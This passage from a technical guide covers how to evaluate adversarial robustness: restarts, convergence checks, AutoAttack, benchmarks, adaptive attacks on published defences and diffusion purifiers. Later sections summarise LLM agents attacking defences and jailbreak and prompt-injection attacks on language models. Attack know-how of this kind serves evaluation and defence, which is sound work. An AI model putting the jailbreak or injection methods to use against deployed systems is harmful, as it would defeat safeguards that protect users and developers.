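where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the ratio is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.5. The formula needs at least three classes, so an evaluator can't use it on a malware detector that only answers "harmful" or "harmless".

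### Restarts

Suppose that PGD, started from a random point, finds an adversarial example for a certain image with probability $p$. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $R$ runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^R.$$

With $p = 0.05$, a single run will probably fail, but the chance that at least one run succeeds is about 64% with 20 runs and about 99% with 100. With $p = 0.001$, that chance is less than 10% with 100 runs, and the evaluator would need about 3,000 runs to raise it to 95%.

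The formula also gives an upper bound on $p$ when every run fails. If 100 runs on an image have all failed, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 3%. This bound applies only to this attack on this image, and it doesn't rule out an adversarial example. In a saturated model, $p$ is close to zero for every image, so restarts waste computing time.

Carlini and colleagues report that using at least ten random starting points has worked well in earlier studies. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) measured how much attack performance drops when an evaluator uses less effort. Its baseline ran each attack for 1,000 steps with eight different settings and five repetitions, then kept the smallest successful change. Using one setting instead of eight reduced the attacks' performance by about 4%. Also cutting the repetitions from five to one increased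 the total loss to between 15% and 19%.

That single setting still has to be sensible. When the step size was wrong by a factor of ten, the Carlini and Wagner attack lost almost half its performance. PGD was less sensitive, but it also became much weaker when its steps were too small.

### Gradient samples and queries

An attack on a randomised model has another setting, the number of gradients that EOT averages at each step. Halving the random error in that average takes four times as many gradients. With 100 steps, 20 gradients per step and ten restarts, an attack computes 20,000 gradients for each image, or 20 million for a test set of 1,000.

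Evaluators can save compute by running a fast attack first and using a slower one only on the images where the first fails. On a deterministic model, this doesn't weaken the evaluation, because an image with a known adversarial example needs no further attack.

Extra queries may not help a black-box attack that is poorly suited to the model. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 defence that adds random noise inside the network. NES and SPSA, which estimate the gradient from the model's scores, left it with 79.7% and 78.7% accuracy after up to 20,000 queries per image. A third score-based attack with the same query limit left 48.6%, and a white-box attack adapted to the randomness left 23.5%. Even with twice the queries, an evaluator who ran only NES might still have overestimated the defence's accuracy under attack by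 more than 50 percentage points.

### When has an attack converged?

The usual check is to double the search budget and see whether robust accuracy falls. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps and plotting attack success against steps, which should give a curve that flattens. The same procedure works for restarts, gradient samples and queries. The evaluator should raise each separately, try several step sizes and losses, and then raise all the counts together, because extra restarts may help only once each run is long enough.

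A flat curve shows that adding effort to this attack gains little within the range tested, but many adversarial examples may remain. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attack. Each run of PGD succeeds with probability 0.5 on 400 of the images and with probability 0.001 on another 400, and the last 200 have no adversarial examples. Robust accuracy is about 59.6% after ten restarts and about 59.2% after 20. Most evaluators would stop there, although the true robust accuracy is 20%.

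A different kind of attack may reveal such a gap, but only a certificate can bound it. One model that Croce and Hein tested on handwritten digits came with a proof that its robust accuracy was at least 93.32% at a budget of 0.3. Their attacks reduced it to 93.96%. The true figure therefore lies between the two, and further attacks could lower the measured result by at most 0.64 points. Most evaluators have no such lower bound to help them decide when to stop.

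An evaluation report should give the settings for every attack and the results at half and double the chosen effort. Carlini suggested in 2018 that evaluators start with at least 1,000 steps. A fixed minimum is easy to audit, but Croce and Hein warn that the number of steps alone is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

### Sampling error

A strong attack on too few images gives an imprecise result. If a model classifies 14 of 100 attacked images correctly, its robust accuracy under that attack is 14% on those images, but the 95% confidence interval for similar images is roughly 8% to 22%. For a second model that classifies 20 of 100 correctly, the interval is roughly 13% to 29%. The intervals overlap so much that the test doesn't show which model is more robust.

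For larger samples, a good approximation to the margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}},$$

where $r$ is the measured robust accuracy and $n$ the number of images. At 14%, the margin is about 2.2 points with 1,000 images and 0.7 points with 10,000. Near 50%, where it is widest, a margin of one point takes about 9,600 images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses 1,024 images to measure robustness at several perturbation budgets, which gives a margin of up to three points. That is enough to show large differences.

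Evaluators can compare two models more precisely by attacking both on the same images and counting those on which the results differ. Suppose the scores are again 14 and 20 out of 100, and that only the first model withstands the attack on three images and only the second on nine. If the models were equally robust, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time, so the result is inconclusive. With ten times as many images and the same proportions, the split would be 30 to 90, which would be very unlikely if the models were equally robust.

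This statistical uncertainty doesn't apply to the doubling check. If PGD with 200 steps breaks 12 images that survived 100 steps, the shorter attack missed 12 adversarial examples.

### AutoAttack

Choosing all these settings leaves a lot of room for error and wishful thinking. Croce and Hein therefore fixed them in advance when they built AutoAttack. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as broken if any of them succeeds:

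- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss runs once for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the ratio of logit gaps runs for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label, using gradients of the logits, and also tries nine wrong labels for 100 steps each.
- Square Attack uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

This comes to 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries for an image that survives every attack. Croce and Hein combined the attacks because each failed badly on some model where another worked. The table shows the accuracy that each attack left on five models and the accuracy each model's designers had reported. The first four models classify CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 8/255 or 0.031, and the last classifies handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3.

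| Designers of the model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four together | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Chan and colleagues | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
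| Zhang and colleagues | 95.32% | 94.88% | 96.84% | 93.97% | 93.96% | 96.38% |

On Pang's model, changing only the loss and the choice of target label reduced accuracy from 89.48% to zero. On Xiao's model, FAB failed on every image, and the gradient-free Square Attack did better than every gradient attack, which is a well-known sign of gradient masking. On Mądry's adversarially trained model, the results of the three gradient attacks are within half a percentage point of each other. Because the methods are so different, this is decent evidence that the gradients are useful.

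AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of 13 of the 49 deterministic models in the study by more than ten points. It beat the designers' figure for every model but one, where it fell short by 0.03 points. The designers of that model had used 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, so a varied set of attacks with moderate effort nearly matched a very large search with a single method.

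The standard version of AutoAttack is the wrong test for randomised models, so Croce and Hein made a different version for them. They averaged 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD, averaged over 20 runs of the model in Square Attack, and left out FAB because the images it returns lie so close to the boundary between two labels that a little randomness can undo the attack.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Its settings suit the models they developed it on, and at least one ensemble defence later withstood it but fell to an attack adapted to that defence. AutoAttack adjusts its step size but never increases its search budget, so evaluators should apply the doubling check to it too.

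### RobustBench

*VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. In 2022, Liu and colleagues reported more than 120 defences on its leaderboard. If an entry also lists an accuracy lower than its AutoAttack score, a buyer should use the lower figure.

In Croce and Hein's 2020 study, the highest accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 59.53%, for a model by Carmon and colleagues trained with additional data. Some models in the ranking were much closer together. For example, two adjacent models scored 49.25% and 49.12%, and that difference of 13 images in 10,000 is far too small to show that one is more robust.

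The leaderboard lists only models trained for robustness, so it doesn't show how much clean accuracy they lose through that training. *VanillaBench* adds ordinary networks for comparison and finds that recent robust models have come closer to them in clean accuracy, but that a substantial gap remains, particularly on CIFAR-100.

### AttackBench

Two programs meant to run the same attack may give very different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 gradient attacks in 102 implementations, taken from popular software libraries and the attacks' original designers. With variations in settings, it tested over 800 configurations.

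To make the comparison fair, they gave every attack the same maximum number of queries per image. They counted each forward pass and each backward pass as one query, because a "step" may take two passes in one attack and many more in another. Their program stopped any attack that reached the limit and always kept the best image found.

They then scored each attack against the best result that any of the attacks had achieved on each image. Let $\rho$ be the model's clean accuracy, and let $\varepsilon_0$ be the perturbation budget at which the combined attacks bring accuracy to zero. If $S_a$ is the area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget for attack $a$, up to $\varepsilon_0$, and $S_*$ is the same area for the combined attacks, the attack's optimality is

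$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - S_*}.$$

An attack that always matches the best known result scores 1, and an attack that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0. The final score is the average over several models.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarised attack results for nine networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Only a few attacks, including Auto-PGD, did consistently well. But Auto-PGD's optimality on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in ART. The paper attributes such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

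Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy, and the best attacks reduce its accuracy to 30% on average over the range of budgets. An attack with 90.9% optimality would reduce it to about 35%, while one with 26% optimality would reduce it only to about 74%. An auditor who reports only "we ran Auto-PGD" could have run either attack.

The benchmark also revealed five programming errors, and some attacks crashed or couldn't run properly. An auditor should therefore record the library, its version and all the settings, and first try the attack program on a model with known weaknesses. The optimality score is also limited because it compares an attack with the best of the other attacks tested. If every attack misses the same adversarial examples, the best one still scores close to 1.

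### Curves

A robust accuracy figure applies to one perturbation budget and one search budget, and changing either can change which of two models ranks higher. Dong and colleagues compared TRADES with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation budget of 8/255 (about 0.03), an iterative white-box attack left TRADES with 56.8% accuracy and the other model with 48.3%. TRADES was also ahead at 0.05, but behind at 0.15. A buyer who expects large perturbations might therefore prefer ordinary adversarial training, even though it scored lower at the standard budget of 8/255.

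Plotting accuracy against perturbation budget need not take much extra work. Some attacks, including FAB, look for the smallest change that fools the model, so one run gives the whole curve. If the smallest changes found for five images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08, accuracy is 40% at a budget of 0.03 and 20% at 0.05. With PGD, the evaluator can use binary search to look for the smallest successful budget for each image.

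The curve also shows when an attack isn't working. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) tested attacks on two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, using 500 questions. The attacks ran PGD for between 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest. Even at the largest budget, 255/255, which puts no limit on how much the image can change, LLaVA answered 51.4% of the questions correctly and Llama 31.4%.

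Some of those answers may be guesses, since a model can often get a yes-or-no question right without using the picture. But an attacker with no limit could choose a picture that makes the guess wrong. Llama's accuracy also rose from 32.4% at a budget of 4/255 to 37.4% at 128/255, even though a working attack should do at least as well with the larger budget.

Fox and colleagues concluded that Llama seemed less sensitive to larger changes, but a weak attack is at least as likely an explanation. They put their margin of error at three to four points, so chance may account for part of the rise, but it can't account for LLaVA's 51.4%. Running the attack for 1,000 steps would have been a useful check, as would showing both models a plain grey picture.

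The other curve worth plotting is accuracy against search effort. Dong and colleagues give the example of two defences that both end at zero accuracy, one after ten steps and the other after 100. The second is harder to attack, though it is no more robust in the worst case. A white-box attacker can easily run 90 more steps. But if an attacker has to pay for every query, a defence whose accuracy starts to fall only after 50,000 queries may offer real protection, at least until a more efficient attack appears.

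### Choosing the perturbation budget

Many evaluations limit the change to each pixel to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 because earlier ones did. Readers can therefore compare results, but they learn little about any particular product. The same limit can also affect different images very differently. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a handwritten digit after changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, while changes of 0.2 make most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters as long as the program still does its damage.

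A better starting point is what the attacker can change and what would still cause harm. Someone who wants to get a violent picture past a social network's filter controls every pixel and doesn't mind some visible grain, so a budget that allows only invisible changes is too small. The evaluator could show people increasingly distorted pictures and set the budget at the point where they no longer recognise the content. A smaller budget is reasonable if a doctor checks every scan before acting on a model's reading of it, because the attacker then has to avoid visible changes.

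The evaluator should fix this budget before seeing any results and extend the curve well beyond it, in case they underestimated the attacker's resources.

The kind of harm also affects how to interpret the accuracy at that budget. Suppose the filter has 60% robust accuracy, and an attacker has five violent pictures and needs only one to get through. If the pictures are like those in the test set and the filter's errors on them are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.6^5$, or about 92%. An attacker with white-box access can also avoid blocked uploads by testing the pictures on a private copy of the filter and uploading only one that works.

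## Why must the attack be adapted to the defence?

A bigger search budget doesn't help an attack that climbs the wrong loss or follows gradients that the defence has scrambled. Evaluators therefore write adaptive attacks, which they design for one particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. The job usually has four steps:

1. Read the code and find the component that blocks the optimisation, such as a rounding step or a random transformation.
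2. Replace that component with something smoother, or average over its randomness.
3. Choose a loss that rises only when the attack gets closer to its goal.
4. Test the resulting images on the original, unmodified defence.

The evaluator can do anything in the first three steps, because an image counts as a successful attack only if it fools the real defence in the fourth. BPDA and EOT are tools for the second step, but the evaluator still has to choose which component to replace and which loss to use.

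### The 2020 study of thirteen defences

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, set out this approach by attacking thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and describing how they found each attack. (Their list overlaps with the thirteen defences that Zimmermann and colleagues later used for the binarization test, but the two are not the same.)

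Almost no designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks in 2017. About a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still used known techniques to push the accuracy of all thirteen defences they tested well below the published figures. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without checking whether it suited their own. Designers confirmed the new results for twelve of the defences and didn't reply about the thirteenth.

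The table gives five of the cases, all on CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 or 0.031.

| Defence | Main change to the attack | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | Average the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Remove numerically unstable steps and change the loss | 57% | Under 5% |
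| Max-Mahalanobis centres | Aim at the reference point of a wrong class | 24% | Under 0.5% |
| ME-Net, without adversarial training | Average 40 gradients at each step | 35% | 15% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, generative version | Use a loss that matches the goal | 55% | 37% |

The third case shows why copying an old attack is not enough. The model's largest logit was near 0 and the others were near −200, a pattern that resembled defensive distillation. Dividing the logits by a constant had broken distillation, but here it lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. This defence gives an image the label of the fixed reference point closest to its features. When Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack to move the features directly towards a wrong class's reference point, accuracy fell to almost zero.

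The paper on the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. This was a warning sign, because an attack with that budget can turn every picture grey, leaving at most 10% accuracy. The paper overlooked the warning and even cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking. The reported accuracy was too high because a chain of exponentials and logarithms in the code made the gradients numerically unstable.

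In the last case, the problem was the attack's loss. The defence trains one detector for each class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack used the highest score among the wrong classes as the loss to maximise. Suppose the correct class scores 5 and the best wrong class scores 2. If a change to the image raises both scores by 10, the loss rises from 2 to 12, but the label stays the same because the correct class now scores 15. The gap between the two scores is a better loss because the same change leaves it at −3. Tramèr and colleagues used this gap and tried each wrong class in turn. They had at first expected the defence to hold because its designers seemed to have done everything right.

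Attacks on detectors need their own kind of loss. One detector in the study, by Roth and colleagues, rejected an image if its logits shifted too much when the detector added noise. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier labels with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images so close to the decision boundary that noise flips the label. The detector can flag both kinds, and its designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues adjusted each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. The detector then caught 17% of the images, and none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

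They advise against using even these attacks as templates, because for any given attack someone can build a defence that blocks it without being robust. Surviving earlier adaptive attacks is therefore little more than a sanity check for a new defence.

### An ensemble with interpretable gradients

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) presented a defence that looked unusually convincing. It gives the network several copies of the image at once, at different resolutions (32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side for CIFAR-10), each with its own random noise, small shifts and changes of colour. It also takes predictions from several earlier layers as well as the last. An attack that makes the final layer predict "car" for a picture of a dog often leaves the middle layers predicting "dog".

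A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions so that no single layer can dominate. Suppose three layers score "dog" and "cat" at (2, 1), (3, 1) and (0, 40), because the attacker has fooled only the third. A plain average gives 1.7 for dog and 14 for cat, so the fooled layer decides the answer. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score, which leaves (0, −1), (0, −2) and (−40, 0). It then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers, which is 0 for both classes. Finally, it takes, for example, the second-highest remaining score for each class, which is 0 for dog and −1 for cat, so the answer is still "dog".

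The output now depends on only a few of the scores, and any small edit to the image can change which ones. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted this effect because it keeps changing what the attacker has to target, but it also makes the gradient a poor guide for the attack.

They reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to or above the best on record, without any adversarial training. As further evidence, they used unbounded attacks to optimise images from scratch for a chosen class. People could recognise the class in the resulting images, whereas ordinary networks produce something like static. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples usually look meaningful to people will also be robust.

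The success of an unbounded attack is weak evidence about the gradients at 8/255. The result was reassuring because the attack could evidently optimise through the whole defence, which seemed to rule out masking, and because earlier researchers had seen similar pictures from models that really were robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, ran two tests for gradient masking. In the first, they plotted the loss in two directions around an image and found a surface covered in spikes. Fixing the random choices made the surface much smoother, though one substantial local minimum remained. Averaging over many random draws also smoothed its overall shape but left small spikes. The second was the binarization test, which plants adversarial examples for the attack to find. The original attack found them for only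 60% of images, below the 95% needed to pass.

Their own attack used a copy of the defence that replaced CrossMax with a plain average. They made adversarial examples on the copy and tested them on the real defence. The table shows the accuracy after each addition.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
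| Adding transfer from the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Adding EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Adding further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

AutoAttack's 61.8% is lower than the published 72% because Zhang and colleagues trained the model with the designers' public code, and the designers had not released their larger models. Replacing CrossMax brought the largest single drop on CIFAR-10, 21.4 points. Tuning the attack removed another 16 points by using more steps, averaging up to 100 gradients at each step and computing the loss from the logits. An evaluator who stopped at 27.5%, before this tuning, would have used an adaptive attack and still reported more than twice the final accuracy.

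These are averages over ten runs on 100 images. The spread between runs was two or three points for most CIFAR-10 results, and the small sample adds an uncertainty of about six points either way at 11%. These uncertainties are far too small to explain a fall from 61.8%.

### The error in the first evaluation

An earlier version of the evaluation reported accuracy close to zero, but *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that its attack exceeded the 8/255 perturbation limit. The attack ran PGD in several rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three. With the default 20 rounds it could reach 160/255, 20 times the limit, though the corrected evaluation describes the perturbations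 as ten times too large. In either case, the result could not refute a claim of robustness to perturbations within 8/255.

Zhang and the senior author, Tramèr, acknowledged the mistake, and the corrected evaluation uses two separate scripts. The first runs the attack and saves the finished images to disk. The second, which shares none of the attack's code, loads the images and tests them on the original defence. It can also compare each image with its original and reject any changed by more than the budget allows. This precaution takes almost no extra effort and would have caught the error.

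Fort still disputes how weak the defence is. With the limit enforced, he measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that combines 54 layers. That is higher than the 13.8% in the table but far below the 48% he and Lakshminarayanan had reported.

His other objection concerns what should count as a successful attack. He showed a lecture audience two attacked images, a house that the model now classified as a road and a sea that it classified as a mountain. Given a short list of labels, most of the audience chose the model's label. If a change of 8/255 alters what people see, the model hasn't made a mistake and the budget is too large for that image. Two hand-picked images can't show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their perturbations looked meaningful while others did not. But evaluators could easily find out how often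 attacks change what people see by showing people a random sample of the successful ones.

The case weakens interpretable gradients as evidence of robustness. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences from 2020, also had interpretable gradients, but its accuracy fell to 15%.

### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion purifiers have caused a longer argument. They add noise to an image, remove it over many small steps and pass the result to an ordinary classifier. Computing an exact gradient requires backpropagating through every step. A straightforward program stores all the intermediate images, which can take more memory than a GPU has, so evaluators used approximations.

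The simplest approximation is BPDA with the identity function, which treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. This works well on milder defences such as JPEG compression. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences on 60 pages of a web shop that an AI agent has to read. With a JPEG defence, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 8.3% against one who attacked through it with BPDA. With a defence that adds random noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%, even though the attack averaged only two random draws at each step.

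A diffusion purifier changes even a clean image substantially, so the identity function approximates it poorly. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) gives this as the reason BPDA works on filters and compression but does much worse on diffusion. A more elaborate approximation may not help either. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on 100 images that used a separate neural network to approximate the purifier's gradient. Accuracy after the attack was 69%, higher than before it and about the same as after adding random noise. Reporting that figure as robust accuracy would have been misleading because the attack was broken. A later attack succeeded against a weaker purifier with nine diffusion steps, but it took two days on two A100 GPUs.

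The original evaluation of DiffPure, the best-known of these defences, went further and computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards instead of storing every step. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) objected that the accuracy of the numerical solver limits the accuracy of these gradients. Other researchers then attacked a surrogate for the purification process, or saved memory by storing only some of the intermediate images and recomputing the rest. *ADBM* (2024) judged those evaluations insufficient too, partly because the surrogate attack didn't compute the full gradient.

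Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, traced the defence's apparent robustness to two mistakes, inaccurate gradients and scoring each adversarial example on a single random purification. They argue that a correct gradient attack manipulates the diffusion model itself, so that the purifier produces the attacker's image instead of removing the changes. With both mistakes fixed, they found that the defence collapses. Talluri adds that it also collapsed when it purified each image several times and took a majority vote. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) has since described a way to compute exact gradients with memory use that doesn't grow with the number of purification steps, so limited memory is becoming a poor reason for not using the full gradient.

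The scoring mistake affects any randomised defence. Suppose an adversarial example fools the defence on 20% of runs. A single run has an 80% chance of missing it, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 89% chance of getting through at least once. Attackers who can resubmit also need a different way to search for adversarial examples. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) explains that averaging gradients over all purifications can leave an attack with no useful direction. If raising a pixel value helps the attack on half of the random draws and hurts it on the other half, the average gradient for that pixel is close to zero. The DiffHammer attack concentrates on the vulnerable purifications instead.

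Counting every failure over repeated runs can also make the defence look weaker than it is. If it misreads a clean image on 5% of runs, it will get that image wrong at least once in ten runs about 40% of the time, even without an attack. A 5% error rate is realistic, since one randomised digit classifier in the 2020 study misread unchanged images 5% to 10% of the time. An evaluator who allows ten submissions should therefore also report accuracy on clean images under the same ten-submission rule.

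### Can software write the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. AutoAttack had been tried on four of the thirteen defences they studied, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely. Newer tools mostly choose better among existing attacks. Auto-ART, for example, has more than 50 attacks and uses stored results from earlier ones to choose which to try next, according to Talluri. That may save time, but it doesn't identify which component of the defence blocks the optimisation.

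*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on language models could break defences on their own. The benchmark contains 51 implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. The agent received the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and succeeded if it brought accuracy below half of the clean accuracy.

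With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences. It broke far fewer of the 51 real ones, though the paper gives the number as 6 in one place and 9 in another. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke more of the real defences (11) but fewer of the simplified ones (13).

The agent had to get through four stages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form, made 22 of them differentiable, and carried out a useful FGSM step on 13 and a successful PGD attack on 11. In one failure, an agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that added up the pixel values. The program ran without errors and the gradient wasn't zero, but its direction didn't help the attack. When PGD failed because of obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

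The low scores also partly reflect difficulty with old, messy code. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. The scores date from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The runs cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so an evaluator may as well try one. The evaluator can easily verify a successful attack by scoring the images, but a failed attack is very weak evidence that the defence is robust, because the agent may never have got the defence running or found the component that blocks the optimisation.

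### Defences for language models

Developers of language models face the same question when they defend against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to give answers its developer wanted it to refuse) or prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads). The attacker searches over words, which brings its own difficulties, but the choice of objective matters as much as it does for images.

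Talluri cites work by Geisler and colleagues, who changed only the objective their attack maximised. The attack's success rate doubled against Meta's Llama 3 and rose from 2% to 50% against a defended model. The 2% had reflected a badly chosen objective more than a strong defence. This is the same failure as the mismatched loss in the detector case, with a much larger effect.

Automated attackers that revise their prompts after each reply also often succeed. In Talluri's summary, one method succeeded 60% to 80% of the time with about 20 queries, and a version that explores several lines of revision at once succeeded 70% to 85%. A system that records which strategies worked before raised success by 20% and cut costs by 46%. These studies used different models and different standards for what counts as harmful, so the percentages can't be used to rank the methods.

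Results from a fixed set of injections are easier to compare, but a fixed set has the same weakness as AutoAttack. AgentDojo, for example, has 97 tasks and 629 injection tests. A developer can learn to block those 629 tests, and an attacker who studies the new defence will write others. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 69% of AgentDojo's tasks without an attack and 45% under attack. GPT-4o is now an old model, so these results are more useful as a lesson about methods than as a measure of today's products.

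### Does the result depend on who attacks?

Results from adaptive attacks are hard to compare because they depend on the attacker's skill and effort. If one team spends a month attacking a defence and reduces its accuracy to 30%, and another spends a day attacking a different defence and reduces its accuracy to 40%, the results don't show which defence is more robust. The second team may just have been less skilled or less patient. Designers also have little incentive to attack their own work as hard as a rival would. A fixed test such as AutoAttack avoids this by running the same attacks on every model.

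However, running the same attack on every model doesn't guarantee the right ranking. Under AutoAttack, the ensemble defence kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model. The adaptive attack then cut the ensemble's accuracy to about 11%, far below the adversarially trained model's 44.04%.

The evaluator's skill also matters much less when an attack succeeds than when it fails. Once the evaluator has saved the adversarial images, anyone with the model can check that they stay within the budget and fool the model, regardless of how the evaluator found them. For a randomised model, the check takes a few repeated runs. When an attack fails, the reader has to judge whether a more skilled attacker would have succeeded.

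Comparing two teams' attacks on the same defence can help with that judgement. The corrected evaluation of the ensemble includes an attack by a second team, Schlarmann, Croce and Hein, based on Auto-PGD. Their attack left the ensemble with 13.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 11.3% and 13.8% for the first team's attack. The agreement is encouraging, but both attacks removed CrossMax and averaged over the randomness, so they could miss the same weaknesses.

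An evaluator can also explain why they stopped looking for a stronger attack. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the asymmetrically trained detectors to 37% in one version and 11% in another, and doubted for several reasons that a better attack would lower it much further. The defence and their attack were both simple, the defence had no obvious source of masking, and raising PGD to 200 steps with ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one point. They also cited the defence's interpretable gradients, but the ensemble case has since made that a much weaker reason.

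Evaluators who want comparable results can run the same fixed attack on every model and then spend the same number of hours adapting an attack to each. If they publish the hours, the code and the failed approaches, the next team can build on their work instead of repeating it.

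## When are gradients hard to exploit without masking?

Adaptive attacks usually need a gradient, and some models have no useful one. A decision tree classifies an input by comparing its features with thresholds, one at a time. The tree's output stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, then jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient attacks fail on every such tree, whether or not it is robust.

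A decision tree with a single split might label a file "harmless" if a certain feature is at least 0.5. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, an attacker can move a feature value of 0.7 anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, and the label stays the same. If the value is 0.55, the attacker can lower it to 0.45 and change the label. The gradient is zero in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether an attack is possible.

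An evaluator therefore needs to check separately whether the gradients lead an attack towards the highest loss within the budget and whether any adversarial examples exist within that budget. The table gives a typical case for each combination of answers.

| | Adversarial examples exist within the budget | No adversarial examples exist within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients are useful | Standard network | Adversarially trained network, where training succeeded |
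| Gradients are not useful | Masked network | Robust decision tree |

The table applies to one input at a time. An adversarially trained network still has adversarial examples for many images, and these images belong in the top left cell. For the one-question tree, the file at 0.7 belongs in the bottom right cell and the file at 0.55 in the bottom left. If a well-run gradient attack fails, the evaluator can rule out only the top left cell.

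Papernot and colleagues broadly define masking as a lack of useful gradients, which covers the whole bottom row, including the robust tree. The narrower definition covers only the bottom left cell. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, counts small, noisy and misdirected gradients as masking, but only in defences that work by breaking attacks. To apply that definition, an evaluator would already have to know why the attack failed.

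The choice of definition matters because many companies use tree-based models. An auditor who uses the broad definition would flag all of them, including some that are provably robust, while one who uses the narrow definition has to look for adversarial examples without relying on gradients.

### Imbalanced gradients

A gradient can also be accurate and still lead an attack astray. Many attacks maximise the margin loss, $z_{\max} - z_y$, where $z_y$ is the logit of the correct class and $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit among the wrong classes. Its gradient is the sum of two terms:

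$$\nabla_x (z_{\max} - z_y) = \nabla_x z_{\max} + \nabla_x(-z_y).$$

If the terms of the loss pull a pixel value in opposite directions, the attack follows the term with the larger gradient. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can be the wrong direction.

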